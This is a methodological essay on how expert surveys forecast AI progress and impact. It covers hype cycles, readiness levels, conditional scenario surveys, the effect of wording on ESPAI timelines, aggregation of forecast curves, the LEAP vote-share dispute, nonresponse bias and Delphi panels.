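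A grid helps only if the ratings vary. In 2024 Gartner rated the benefit of 13 techniques as transformational, 15 as high, none as moderate and one as low. Because 28 of the 29 techniques were in the top two rows, the benefit rating did little to help a manager choose between them. Gartner acknowledged that the distribution was unusual compared with its other hype cycles.

The grid also fails to keep maturity out of the benefit rating. The one technique rated low was quantum AI, which would run AI algorithms on quantum computers. Gartner explained that the field has little business impact today but could transform drug discovery and create new revenue in materials science once the techniques mature. Gartner therefore seems to have rated quantum AI low because it is immature. Yet it rated AGI transformational despite placing it more than ten years away, so it doesn't seem to have treated distant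 technologies consistently.

The hype cycle has a poor record as a description of how technologies develop. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), the investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies back to 2000. He found only a handful of technologies, out of more than 200, that Gartner identified early and that then moved through the cycle roughly as the model implies. This was one investor's reading of the charts, and it tested the cycle more than the benefit ratings.

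The 2024 edition shows why the cycle is difficult to test. Cloud AI services moved back from their position the previous year because new generative products had entered the category. Gartner also dropped one entry for lack of hype and merged another into a broader one. Outsiders can't check whether technologies reached the plateau on time if their categories change or disappear.

### Readiness levels

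The definitions of technology readiness levels don't use the word "major". Engineers assign a technology one of nine levels based on what someone has demonstrated, without considering how much good the technology would do.

How mature an AI technology is depends heavily on how general it has to be. A robot vacuum cleaner has reached the top of the technology readiness scale, while a robot that can tidy any home is far lower. In *Futures of Artificial Intelligence Through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo therefore plotted readiness against generality for a range of AI technologies. They found that narrow versions of a technology could reach high levels while more general versions remained well below. Their individual ratings are now out of date, because language models have since made many general abilities available in products. But the method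 still shows why two people who both know the facts can disagree about whether an area is mature.

Someone must still choose which degree of generality to rate, and that choice brings impact back into the judgment of maturity. A funder who rates robotics by its ability to clean any home has probably chosen that ability because it would matter more than a better vacuum cleaner. A chart of readiness against generality at least shows which degree was chosen, whereas a survey leaves it unstated.

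Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale for a different purpose in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Their levels run from 0 to 9, and a team reviews its system before moving it to the next level. A system can also move back, for instance if the team finds a problem with its data. This suits a company developing a particular product, but it would be hard to apply to generative AI as a whole, which contains systems at every level. Readiness levels also describe only the present, so a funder can't tell from them how long the next step will take, and there is no reason to expect each level to take equally long.

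### Conditional questions

Another approach is to describe a future level of capability and ask what would follow from it. The survey's designers define what counts as a major advance, so respondents don't have to. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They asked how likely various levels of AI progress were and, separately, what the American economy would look like under them.

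Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasting) and 401 members of the public. Respondents chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
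- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or even days.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that the descriptions covered what AI could do, and that regulation or practical difficulties might delay adoption. They also counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This test is stricter than technical feasibility alone, and it includes part of the cost barrier to adoption in the capability question.

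The economists' answers for 2030 were as follows. The probabilities are averages and the other figures are medians.

| Scenario | Probability | Annual economic growth, 2025–2029 | Work hours assisted by generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% |
| No scenario assumed | – | 2.5% | 10.1% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.5%, which matches the forecast with no scenario assumed. The same calculation for work hours gives 12.6%, somewhat above the 10.1% forecast with no scenario assumed. A weighted average of medians doesn't have to equal the overall median, so neither result proves that respondents reasoned consistently or inconsistently.

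The forecasts of work hours are especially informative because they separate adoption from capability. Even if AI surpassed people in most cognitive tasks by 2030, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only about a quarter of work hours that year. To explain why growth would be modest, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity, cars and personal computers.

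The groups' forecasts differed more for later years. For 2045–2049, the median economist forecast annual growth of 2.5% with no scenario assumed and 3.5% under the rapid scenario. The median forecast under the rapid scenario was 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts.

Karger and colleagues found that economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability tended to forecast slightly higher growth, but that their forecasts largely overlapped with those of the other economists. A strong halo effect would probably have produced a clearer difference. This evidence is only indirect, since economists who spent an average of eight hours on numerical forecasts may be less prone to a halo effect than researchers who tick boxes on a scale from 1 to 10.

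Karger and colleagues also used the survey to test a 2025 argument by the economist Tom Cunningham that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, and much less about its economic consequences. They divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into several parts. About 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would occur accounted for only 0.3%. They concluded that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

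These figures probably overstate the contrast. The calculation needed each respondent's range of possible outcomes, which Karger and colleagues had collected only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast with no scenario assumed, so they had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%, and merging the two scenarios hides much of that disagreement about capability. The results for 2050 have a similar problem because the scenarios end in 2030. If two economists imagined the same AI in 2030 but very different AI in 2045, the calculation would count this as disagreement about economics.

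Karger and colleagues acknowledge that bundling research, coding, creativity and robotics into each scenario is another limitation, because respondents who imagined different mixtures would appear to disagree about economics even if they did not. Respondents' written explanations suggest that most departures from the descriptions went the same way, with faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics, so the problem may be small. Ratings of broad research areas have the same problem.

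Conditional questions also take a lot of work. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and paid participants $100 an hour, but only 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. A yearly survey of 43 topics could hardly ask each respondent for eight hours. A planner who uses the results also has to recognise which scenario is under way. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signs that would justify revising long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

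### Multiplying the parts

An analyst can use conditional questions to compare research areas by splitting the expected effect into three parts:

Expected effect = chance of the advance by a set date × chance of adoption if the advance happens × size of the effect if people adopt it

Suppose advances in two areas would have equally large effects, measured in points. The advance in the mature area is likely but few people would adopt it, whereas the one in the immature area is less likely but people would probably adopt it if it came.

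| Area | Chance of the advance | Chance of adoption | Size of effect | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 0.8 | 0.25 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Immature | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8 | 1.92 |

The less mature area has the larger expected impact, 1.92 against 1.6, although its advance is less than half as likely. But the two would be equal if the chance of adoption in the mature area were 0.3 instead of 0.25. A funder who saw only the maturity ratings would not know that the decision depended on this small difference in adoption.

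The example also shows why an impact rating on its own is ambiguous. A respondent who assumes that people adopt the advance would rate both areas 8. Someone who assumes only that the advance happens would multiply by the chance of adoption, giving 2 for the mature area and 6.4 for the immature one. Someone who assumes neither would also multiply by the chance that the advance happens, giving 1.6 and 1.92. All three agree about the future, and each has answered the question reasonably. But the last respondent's ratings already account for the chance that the advance won't arrive, so an index that adds a separate rating for timing, as the Radar's does, would count maturity twice.

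The chance of adoption must be conditional on the advance having happened, and the advance and its adoption both need deadlines, because an advance in 2034 leaves little time for adoption by 2035. All three parts of the calculation must also refer to the same version of the technology. In the opening example, raising the required score from 50 to 90 would lower the chance of the advance by any given date but would probably increase the effect. An analyst who combined the chance for the 50-point version with the effect of the 90-point version would exaggerate the area's importance.

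Treating adoption as a yes-or-no event is also a simplification. An analyst could instead measure adoption as the expected share of people or working hours, as Karger and colleagues did, if the effect grows roughly in proportion to that share. The result is an average, so it can hide differences in risk. A 1% chance of an effect of 160 has the same expected value as the mature area in the table, but a government might prepare for it very differently.

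### A check on existing ratings

Many surveys have collected simple ratings of maturity and impact. An analyst with the individual answers can check how far the two overlap by correlating each respondent's maturity and impact ratings across the areas that person rated. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the ratings have no linear relationship.

Pooling everyone's answers without this step can mislead. Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic each rate four areas from 1 to 10, where higher numbers mean greater maturity or impact.

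| Respondent | Maturity of areas A, B, C, D | Impact of areas A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 7, 9, 7, 9 | 7, 7, 9, 9 |
| Sceptic | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 4, 4 |

The correlation is zero for each respondent, because neither tends to give higher impact ratings to the areas they consider more mature. But pooling all eight pairs of ratings gives a correlation of 0.86, because the enthusiast uses higher numbers for everything. To remove this difference, the analyst subtracts each respondent's average maturity rating from their maturity ratings, does the same for impact, and correlates the results across the whole sample.

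In a Delphi study, the analyst should use first-round answers. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba analysed an earlier Japanese survey and found that repeating the questions drew respondents' answers closer together, particularly on dates. Second-round answers therefore partly reflect how people reacted to the group.

If each respondent's ratings of maturity and impact are strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively, the two ratings contain less separate information than they seem to, and an index that adds them may partly count the same opinion twice. The correlation doesn't prove that respondents confused maturity with impact. Areas close to major advances might really have larger effects, for example because funders have put most money into the areas that matter most. In that case, even perfectly accurate ratings would be strongly correlated.

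The analyst can partly allow for this by also subtracting each area's average rating. The remaining correlation shows whether someone who rates an area's maturity higher than their colleagues do also tends to rate its impact higher. If it is still strongly positive, a halo effect becomes more likely, but so does the possibility that some raters have good reason to raise both ratings, such as knowing of a promising unpublished result. A low correlation does not prove that the two judgments are independent, because the ratings may be too noisy or too bunched to reveal a relationship, as they would be on Gartner's grid, or a halo effect may have cancelled out the effect of differing standards.

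An experiment would give a clearer answer. The organisers could ask a random half of respondents about "major advances" and ask the other half to date a specific event, such as the first robot that can tidy any home. If forecasts of maturity and impact were much less correlated in the second group, the vague wording would explain much of the correlation in the first.

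## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

A question about a specific event is clearer than one about "major advances", but the answers still depend heavily on its phrasing. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings, so a large difference between the groups' answers is unlikely to reflect a difference in expertise. In 2023, two questions that look almost equivalent produced dates 69 years apart.

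### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

For each milestone, ESPAI respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, which are three points on a curve of how likely the milestone is to be feasible by any given year. Half of them answer the fixed-probabilities version, in which they say how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half answer the fixed-years version, in which they say how likely the milestone is to be feasible within three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the longest period is 40 years, because of a mistake in an earlier survey that AI Impacts has repeated for consistency. Each respondent gets the same version throughout.

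A respondent with firm beliefs would describe the same curve in either version. If she thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, she would answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked how likely it is within 20 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers about HLMI in the 2023 survey before any processing, and they differ between the two versions.

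| Version | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% in 5 years | 50% in 20 years | 90% in 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10% in 10 years | 30% in 20 years | 50% in 40 years |

The median answer reaches an even chance after 20 years in one version of the question and after 40 in the other. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), reporting on the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same two-to-one ratio after fitting curves to the answers. Respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 in the fixed-years version.

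The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, and the effect also appears for events less remote than HLMI. Adamczewski's example from the 2023 survey is the job of retail salesperson. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do the job by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities version, about 85% of respondents said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or sooner.

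One possible reason is that the wording of each version suggests an answer. By asking when HLMI will be 90% likely, AI Impacts implies that it eventually will be, and a sceptic has to write "never" to disagree. In the fixed-years version, the sceptic can write 0% three times. At least 15% of fixed-years respondents gave the full automation of labour a 0% chance of happening within 50 years.

Nobody has shown which version gives more accurate forecasts. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, earlier forecasting research offered no clear guidance, so the researchers averaged the two. The published date therefore depends partly on the even split between versions. The 2023 survey would have dated HLMI to about 2040 using only the fixed-probabilities answers and to about 2057 using only the fixed-years answers. Surveys of HLMI shortly before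 ESPAI asked for years at fixed probabilities, which probably produced earlier dates than ESPAI's method would have.

### Every task or every occupation

Which milestone AI Impacts asks about has an even larger effect. Some respondents estimate when HLMI will arrive, which is defined by tasks. Others estimate when labour will be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts tells both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore aspects of work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

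| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of full automation by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 dates come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, which reported on the survey when AI Impacts published it in September 2026, 21 months after respondents had answered. Some dates vary slightly. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, and Grace and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138 for full automation in the 2016 survey, probably because the survey's original report rounded 122 years to 120.

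Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task (HLMI) could presumably do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, or very soon after it, but respondents put it many decades later. In its summary of the 2023 results, AI Impacts noted that the two questions got very different answers "as always".

The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is smaller in years for early dates, but almost as large relative to the time remaining. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, which were 4 and 14 years away. The 50% dates were 24 and 93 years away. Full automation was therefore about 3.5 times as far away as HLMI at the 10% level and 3.9 times as far at the 50% level.

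Because AI Impacts has kept the wording nearly constant, the shifts between its surveys are more informative than the dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared averages for the fixed-probabilities respondents alone, leaving out the most extreme answers. Those averages shifted by about 12 years for HLMI and 38 years for full automation, both too much to be explained easily by chance.

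However, the wording can also affect whether forecasts move earlier or later between surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. The full automation figures are less certain, since they come from only 97 respondents in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. For instance, a researcher might think a surgeon's job includes responsibility for the patient, which doesn't appear on a list of tasks. They also point to two other differences between the questions.

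AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents who dated full automation could allow for a war or another catastrophe. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two forecasts. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while the probability of full automation reaches only 20% in 2051. For the instruction to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to believe that disruption had about a 60% chance of preventing automation by the middle of the century, because 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

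The other difference is the order of the questions. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023 the most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences. These respondents therefore had a hard-to-automate job in mind when they reached the main question, while the HLMI group may have been picturing a generally capable machine.

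The 2016 results support this explanation. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, but expected the automation of AI research to take 109 years. Those who had studied in North America expected 74 and about 124 years. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the automation of AI research should not come decades after HLMI. People who forecast HLMI don't seem to check their answer against the hardest jobs. AI Impacts could test how much the order matters by asking some of the HLMI group about the four occupations first.

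According to Portfolio, the researchers were again unsure why the gap was so large in the 2024 survey, though they thought the different definitions and wording might contribute.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, and assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is better, because respondents' areas don't cover every task, and some are methods rather than abilities.

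Some other changes of wording have made little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents to a question about AI safety research an extra example, on bias in AI systems, and their answers hardly differed from those of the other half. It also worded a question about the risk that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three different ways, and the median answers were all 5% or 10%. Yet Grace and colleagues cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other rare events. It is therefore hard to predict how much a change of wording will matter without testing it.

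### From three answers to one curve

Before AI Impacts can publish a date, it has to combine answers from both versions, which give points at different places on the curve. Its researchers do this in two steps. First they fit a continuous curve to each respondent's three answers, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters. Then they average the curves, year by year:

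Average probability by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

Here F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone will be feasible by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

This date usually differs from the average of the respondents' own 50% dates. Suppose one researcher gives an advance an even chance of arriving within 10 years and another gives it an even chance within 50. Each thinks that, as long as the advance hasn't arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year stays the same. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. It is about 6.7% a year for the first researcher and 1.4% for the second. For a researcher whose median is m years, the probability by year t is:

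F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

| Years from now | Researcher with a 10-year median | Researcher with a 50-year median | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 13% | 31% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 50% |
| 30 | 88% | 34% | 61% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 73% |

The two medians average 30 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% after about 20. By year 20, the first researcher is 75% confident, so the second would have to give 25% or less to keep the average from exceeding 50%. The averaged curve also rises slowly later, because the first researcher has little probability left to add. ESPAI's figures show the same effect, but milder. The two versions of the HLMI question gave 17 and 34 years, which average 25.5, but the combined curve reached 50% after 24.

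An analyst could instead take the median probability for each year. If a third researcher agreed with the 50-year estimate, the median curve would reach 50% after 50 years, while the averaged curve would reach it after 28. Both calculations are valid. The averaged curve gives the probability for someone who trusts each researcher equally, and the median curve gives the middle researcher's probability.

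### How much the method matters

Adamczewski tested both steps on the 2023 data, and the curve fitting looked like the more serious problem. A gamma distribution can match two of a respondent's answers exactly but usually not all three, and the researchers' way of measuring errors sometimes produced a curve that took no account of the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which is odds of about 7,000 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. By Adamczewski's informal assessment, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

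He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three answers, and the combined result barely changed. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect was so small. The replacement curves come from his own commercial software, but he has published the fitted results so that others can check them.

Whether the answers were combined using the mean or the median mattered more, although it had little effect on the 50% date. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, so it makes researchers look more certain of the timing. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gave a probability near zero and another gave one near 100%, so an average around the middle would describe a view that few of them hold.

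Other ways of combining the answers failed. Averaging the years themselves gives a mean of about 784,000 years to an even chance of full automation, because some respondents answer "never", which the researchers enter as 100 million years. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. But it doesn't work here because many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can determine the whole result.

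His preferred summary pools the answers about HLMI and full automation, giving the two questions equal weight, and uses the median curve.

| Curve | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, averaged | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, averaged | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows are Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, which puts full automation slightly earlier than the published date of 2116. The year 2843 reflects the respondents who think full automation is extremely distant or will never happen. They keep the average below 80% for centuries but don't affect the median in the same way.

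Adamczewski pooled the questions because he expected readers to remember only one date, and he found signs that they were choosing the earlier one. Of the 20 articles on the first two pages of Google Scholar results citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

A pooled date makes this kind of selection harder, but it is hard to interpret. If the two questions describe the same event, 2073 is a compromise between two wordings and would change if they were weighted differently. If they describe different events, 2073 is not a forecast for either one. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

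He is most confident about showing how widely the answers vary. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. AI Impacts had published a 95% confidence interval around the average, which is much narrower because it shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. A casual reader could easily mistake that interval for the range of expert opinion. The wider range reflects both real disagreement and the effects of wording, because respondents answered different versions of the question.

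### The LEAP scenario question

In 2025, critics of the LEAP panel said that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, had asked one question and reported the answers as if it had asked another. The institute had shown panelists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, similar to those Karger and colleagues used with economists. It then asked them what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

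On average, the experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, originally presented these figures as the chance of each scenario, as did the full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

The Institute asked about votes because each scenario bundles several kinds of progress, and no single measurement could show which scenario had occurred. A panel vote gives the question a definite result, so the Institute can reward accurate forecasts.

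Critics, including the blogger titotal, objected that a share of the vote isn't a probability. A candidate who is predicted to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning. Likewise, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario gives the same answer whether they are almost certain of that share or think it only slightly more likely than not.

The relationship between the two figures depends on how far the panel would agree. If panelists report the share they expect on average, then:

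Expected vote share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability that the rapid scenario is the best match, a is the share of the panel that would choose it if it were, and b is the share that would choose it if another scenario were the best match. People with very different beliefs about p, a and b can all answer 23%.

| Chance that "rapid" is the best match (p) | Share choosing it if so (a) | Share choosing it if not (b) | Expected vote share |
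|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The vote share equals the probability in the second row because the panel agrees completely, which is unlikely in practice. When the Institute asked the question in 2025, some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while one critic thought it came close to describing AGI. If people disagree this much about the present, they will probably also disagree in 2030 about which scenario AI has reached.

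It's also unclear whether panelists reported the average share they expected or the most likely one. Suppose a panelist sees a 51% chance of progress that everyone would call rapid, and a 49% chance of almost no progress, which no one would call rapid. The average share she expects is 51%, but the most likely share is 100%. Both are reasonable answers to the question as the Institute worded it.

One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities, as long as the text made clear that each scenario was only the best match. By early December 2025, the Institute had revised both the report and the announcement. The revised text says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

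In this form, the result is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, and the Institute can score it after the vote. It is also evidence about what experts expect, since a panelist who thinks rapid progress more likely will usually predict more votes for it. Analysts can compare groups if the groups have similar expectations about how far the panel will agree. But an analyst who needs the chance of rapid progress, for example to calculate its expected effect, can't use the 23% directly.

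Critics also complained about the choice of scenarios. Even the slow one assumes that AI will be a capable assistant, and panelists had no separate option for less progress. The report's author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. That makes the question answerable, but a vote for "slow" could then come from someone who expects the described advances or from someone who expects almost none. The Institute's "slow" label may also have encouraged panelists to think of the scenario as a cautious forecast.

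The Forecasting Research Institute could get a probability from the same vote by asking how likely it is that more than half of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Panelists would then be forecasting a single yes-or-no event. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Institute's April and May 2026 survey instead asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. A date is easier to interpret than a vote share, but someone still has to decide when the scenario has arrived.

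## Who should be asked, and does discussion help?

Who is asked can change an answer as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted ESPAI question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, while the median among AI researchers who answered the original question in 2023 was 5%. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were more than two years apart, but self-selection probably explains part of the gap, since people who come to hear about AI risk may already be worried about it.

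Experts who volunteer predictions in articles and interviews may also be unrepresentative. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short online post, contrasts them with the experts Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled in 1973. Of the 63 answers in the post, only 17 put adult-level AI within 20 years, and 26 put it more than 50 years away. This suggests that polled experts may be more cautious than those who volunteer predictions, but the post presents the poll as a single data point, which isn't enough to establish it.

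### Who answers the large surveys

AI Impacts limits self-selection by inviting researchers from a list of published authors. For the 2023 survey, it collected the names of about 21,800 researchers who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of those addresses worked. Of the people at working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The 2022 survey had a response rate of 17%, but AI Impacts had invited only a random half of the authors at two of the conferences.

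Grace and colleagues tried to attract people to their survey regardless of their opinions. They told recipients only that it was about "the future of AI progress", although the emails linked to earlier surveys, where recipients could learn more. When they tested payment on a small group, many more people replied if offered $50, so they offered it to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes.

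Even so, 85% of the people they reached did not answer. How much this matters depends on how different those people's views are:

Error in the average = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

If non-respondents would have dated an advance 10 years later than respondents did, the survey's average is 8.5 years earlier than it would have been had everyone replied. Nobody knows what the non-respondents would have said, so Grace and colleagues compared other characteristics, using public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the overall rate, and people in Asia at 84%.

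Most of these characteristics had no significant association with forecasts of HLMI. Region did, but it probably had little effect on the average forecast. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those who gave a date. If they replied at the same rate as people living in Asia, their true share would be about 46% (39% ÷ 0.84). Correcting for this would make the average forecast less than a year earlier (0.07 × 11).

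Grace and colleagues also found that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners can't have dominated the sample. These checks are reassuring about the characteristics they cover, but they can't show whether some researchers ignored the invitation because they think such forecasts are worthless. Those researchers might have given later dates.

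Interest in the subject could matter more for questions about impact, but the size of the difference is unclear because two of Grace and colleagues' tables conflict. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The other gives a median of only 5% for people who had thought more, but the median would have to be above 10% if 71% of them answered above 10%.

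For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts used the same six venues. According to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It then removed nearly a quarter of the replies because they came from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for analysis.

The 2024 survey paper warns that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. A higher response rate wouldn't solve this, since people who don't publish there aren't invited. Their absence could make the survey's dates too late if they know of promising unpublished results, but it could also make the dates more reliable if a commercial interest in AI makes people optimistic.

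### Do specialists overrate their own field?

Some surveys ask respondents to rate their own expertise on each topic, which lets analysts compare specialists with everyone else. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, made this comparison using two Delphi surveys, a German one from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more expertise people claimed, the more optimistic they were. Among those who gave themselves the top rating, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised and whether their country could lead in exploiting it.

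Tichy argues that specialists are optimistic because they are involved in the work and underestimate how hard it is to realise an innovation and get people to use it. If this is right, specialists should be most reliable on technical feasibility and least reliable on adoption. Tichy still considers self-rating an acceptable way to choose experts, but recommends mixing top specialists with people who have less specialised knowledge and different employers.

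The Austrian survey was only four years old when Tichy wrote, so most of its long-range forecasts could not yet be checked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that specialists are more optimistic than their colleagues, but weaker evidence that they are too optimistic, since in a fast-moving field they might be right.

AI surveys don't clearly show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI, but they compared groups of only 36 to 65 people, which may be too few to detect a difference of several years. Their respondents also expected the job of AI researcher to become automatable later than the jobs of surgeon, truck driver and retail salesperson. They may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of surgery, or they may overestimate how hard their own work is. Specialists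 can be optimistic about their field's progress and still think their own job is unusually hard to automate.

Generalists such as superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than specialists do. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 among LEAP's experts and 2028 among superforecasters. In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters had mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect less progress.

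### How a Delphi study works

If no single group is clearly best, one option is to recruit a mixed panel and let its members learn from each other. Ordinary meetings do this badly because people defer to whoever is senior or speaks first. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method to keep the exchange of reasons while removing the social pressure. A typical study has five steps:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions.
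2. Each panelist answers alone and anonymously, usually with a short explanation.
3. The organisers send everyone a summary, such as the median, the range of the middle half of answers, and the main arguments on each side.
4. Panelists compare their answers with the summary and either revise them or keep them. The organisers may ask people with unusual answers to explain them.
5. The organisers repeat the exchange for a fixed number of rounds, or until few people are changing their answers.

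Experts' forecasts usually move closer together after discussion, but this can happen without the group learning anything.

| Round | Answers | Median | Mean | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4, 6, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Two, if everyone moves halfway to the median | 7, 8, 10, 15, 20 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Two, if an argument for a later date persuades two people | 4, 12, 16, 20, 30 | 16 | 16.4 | 26 |

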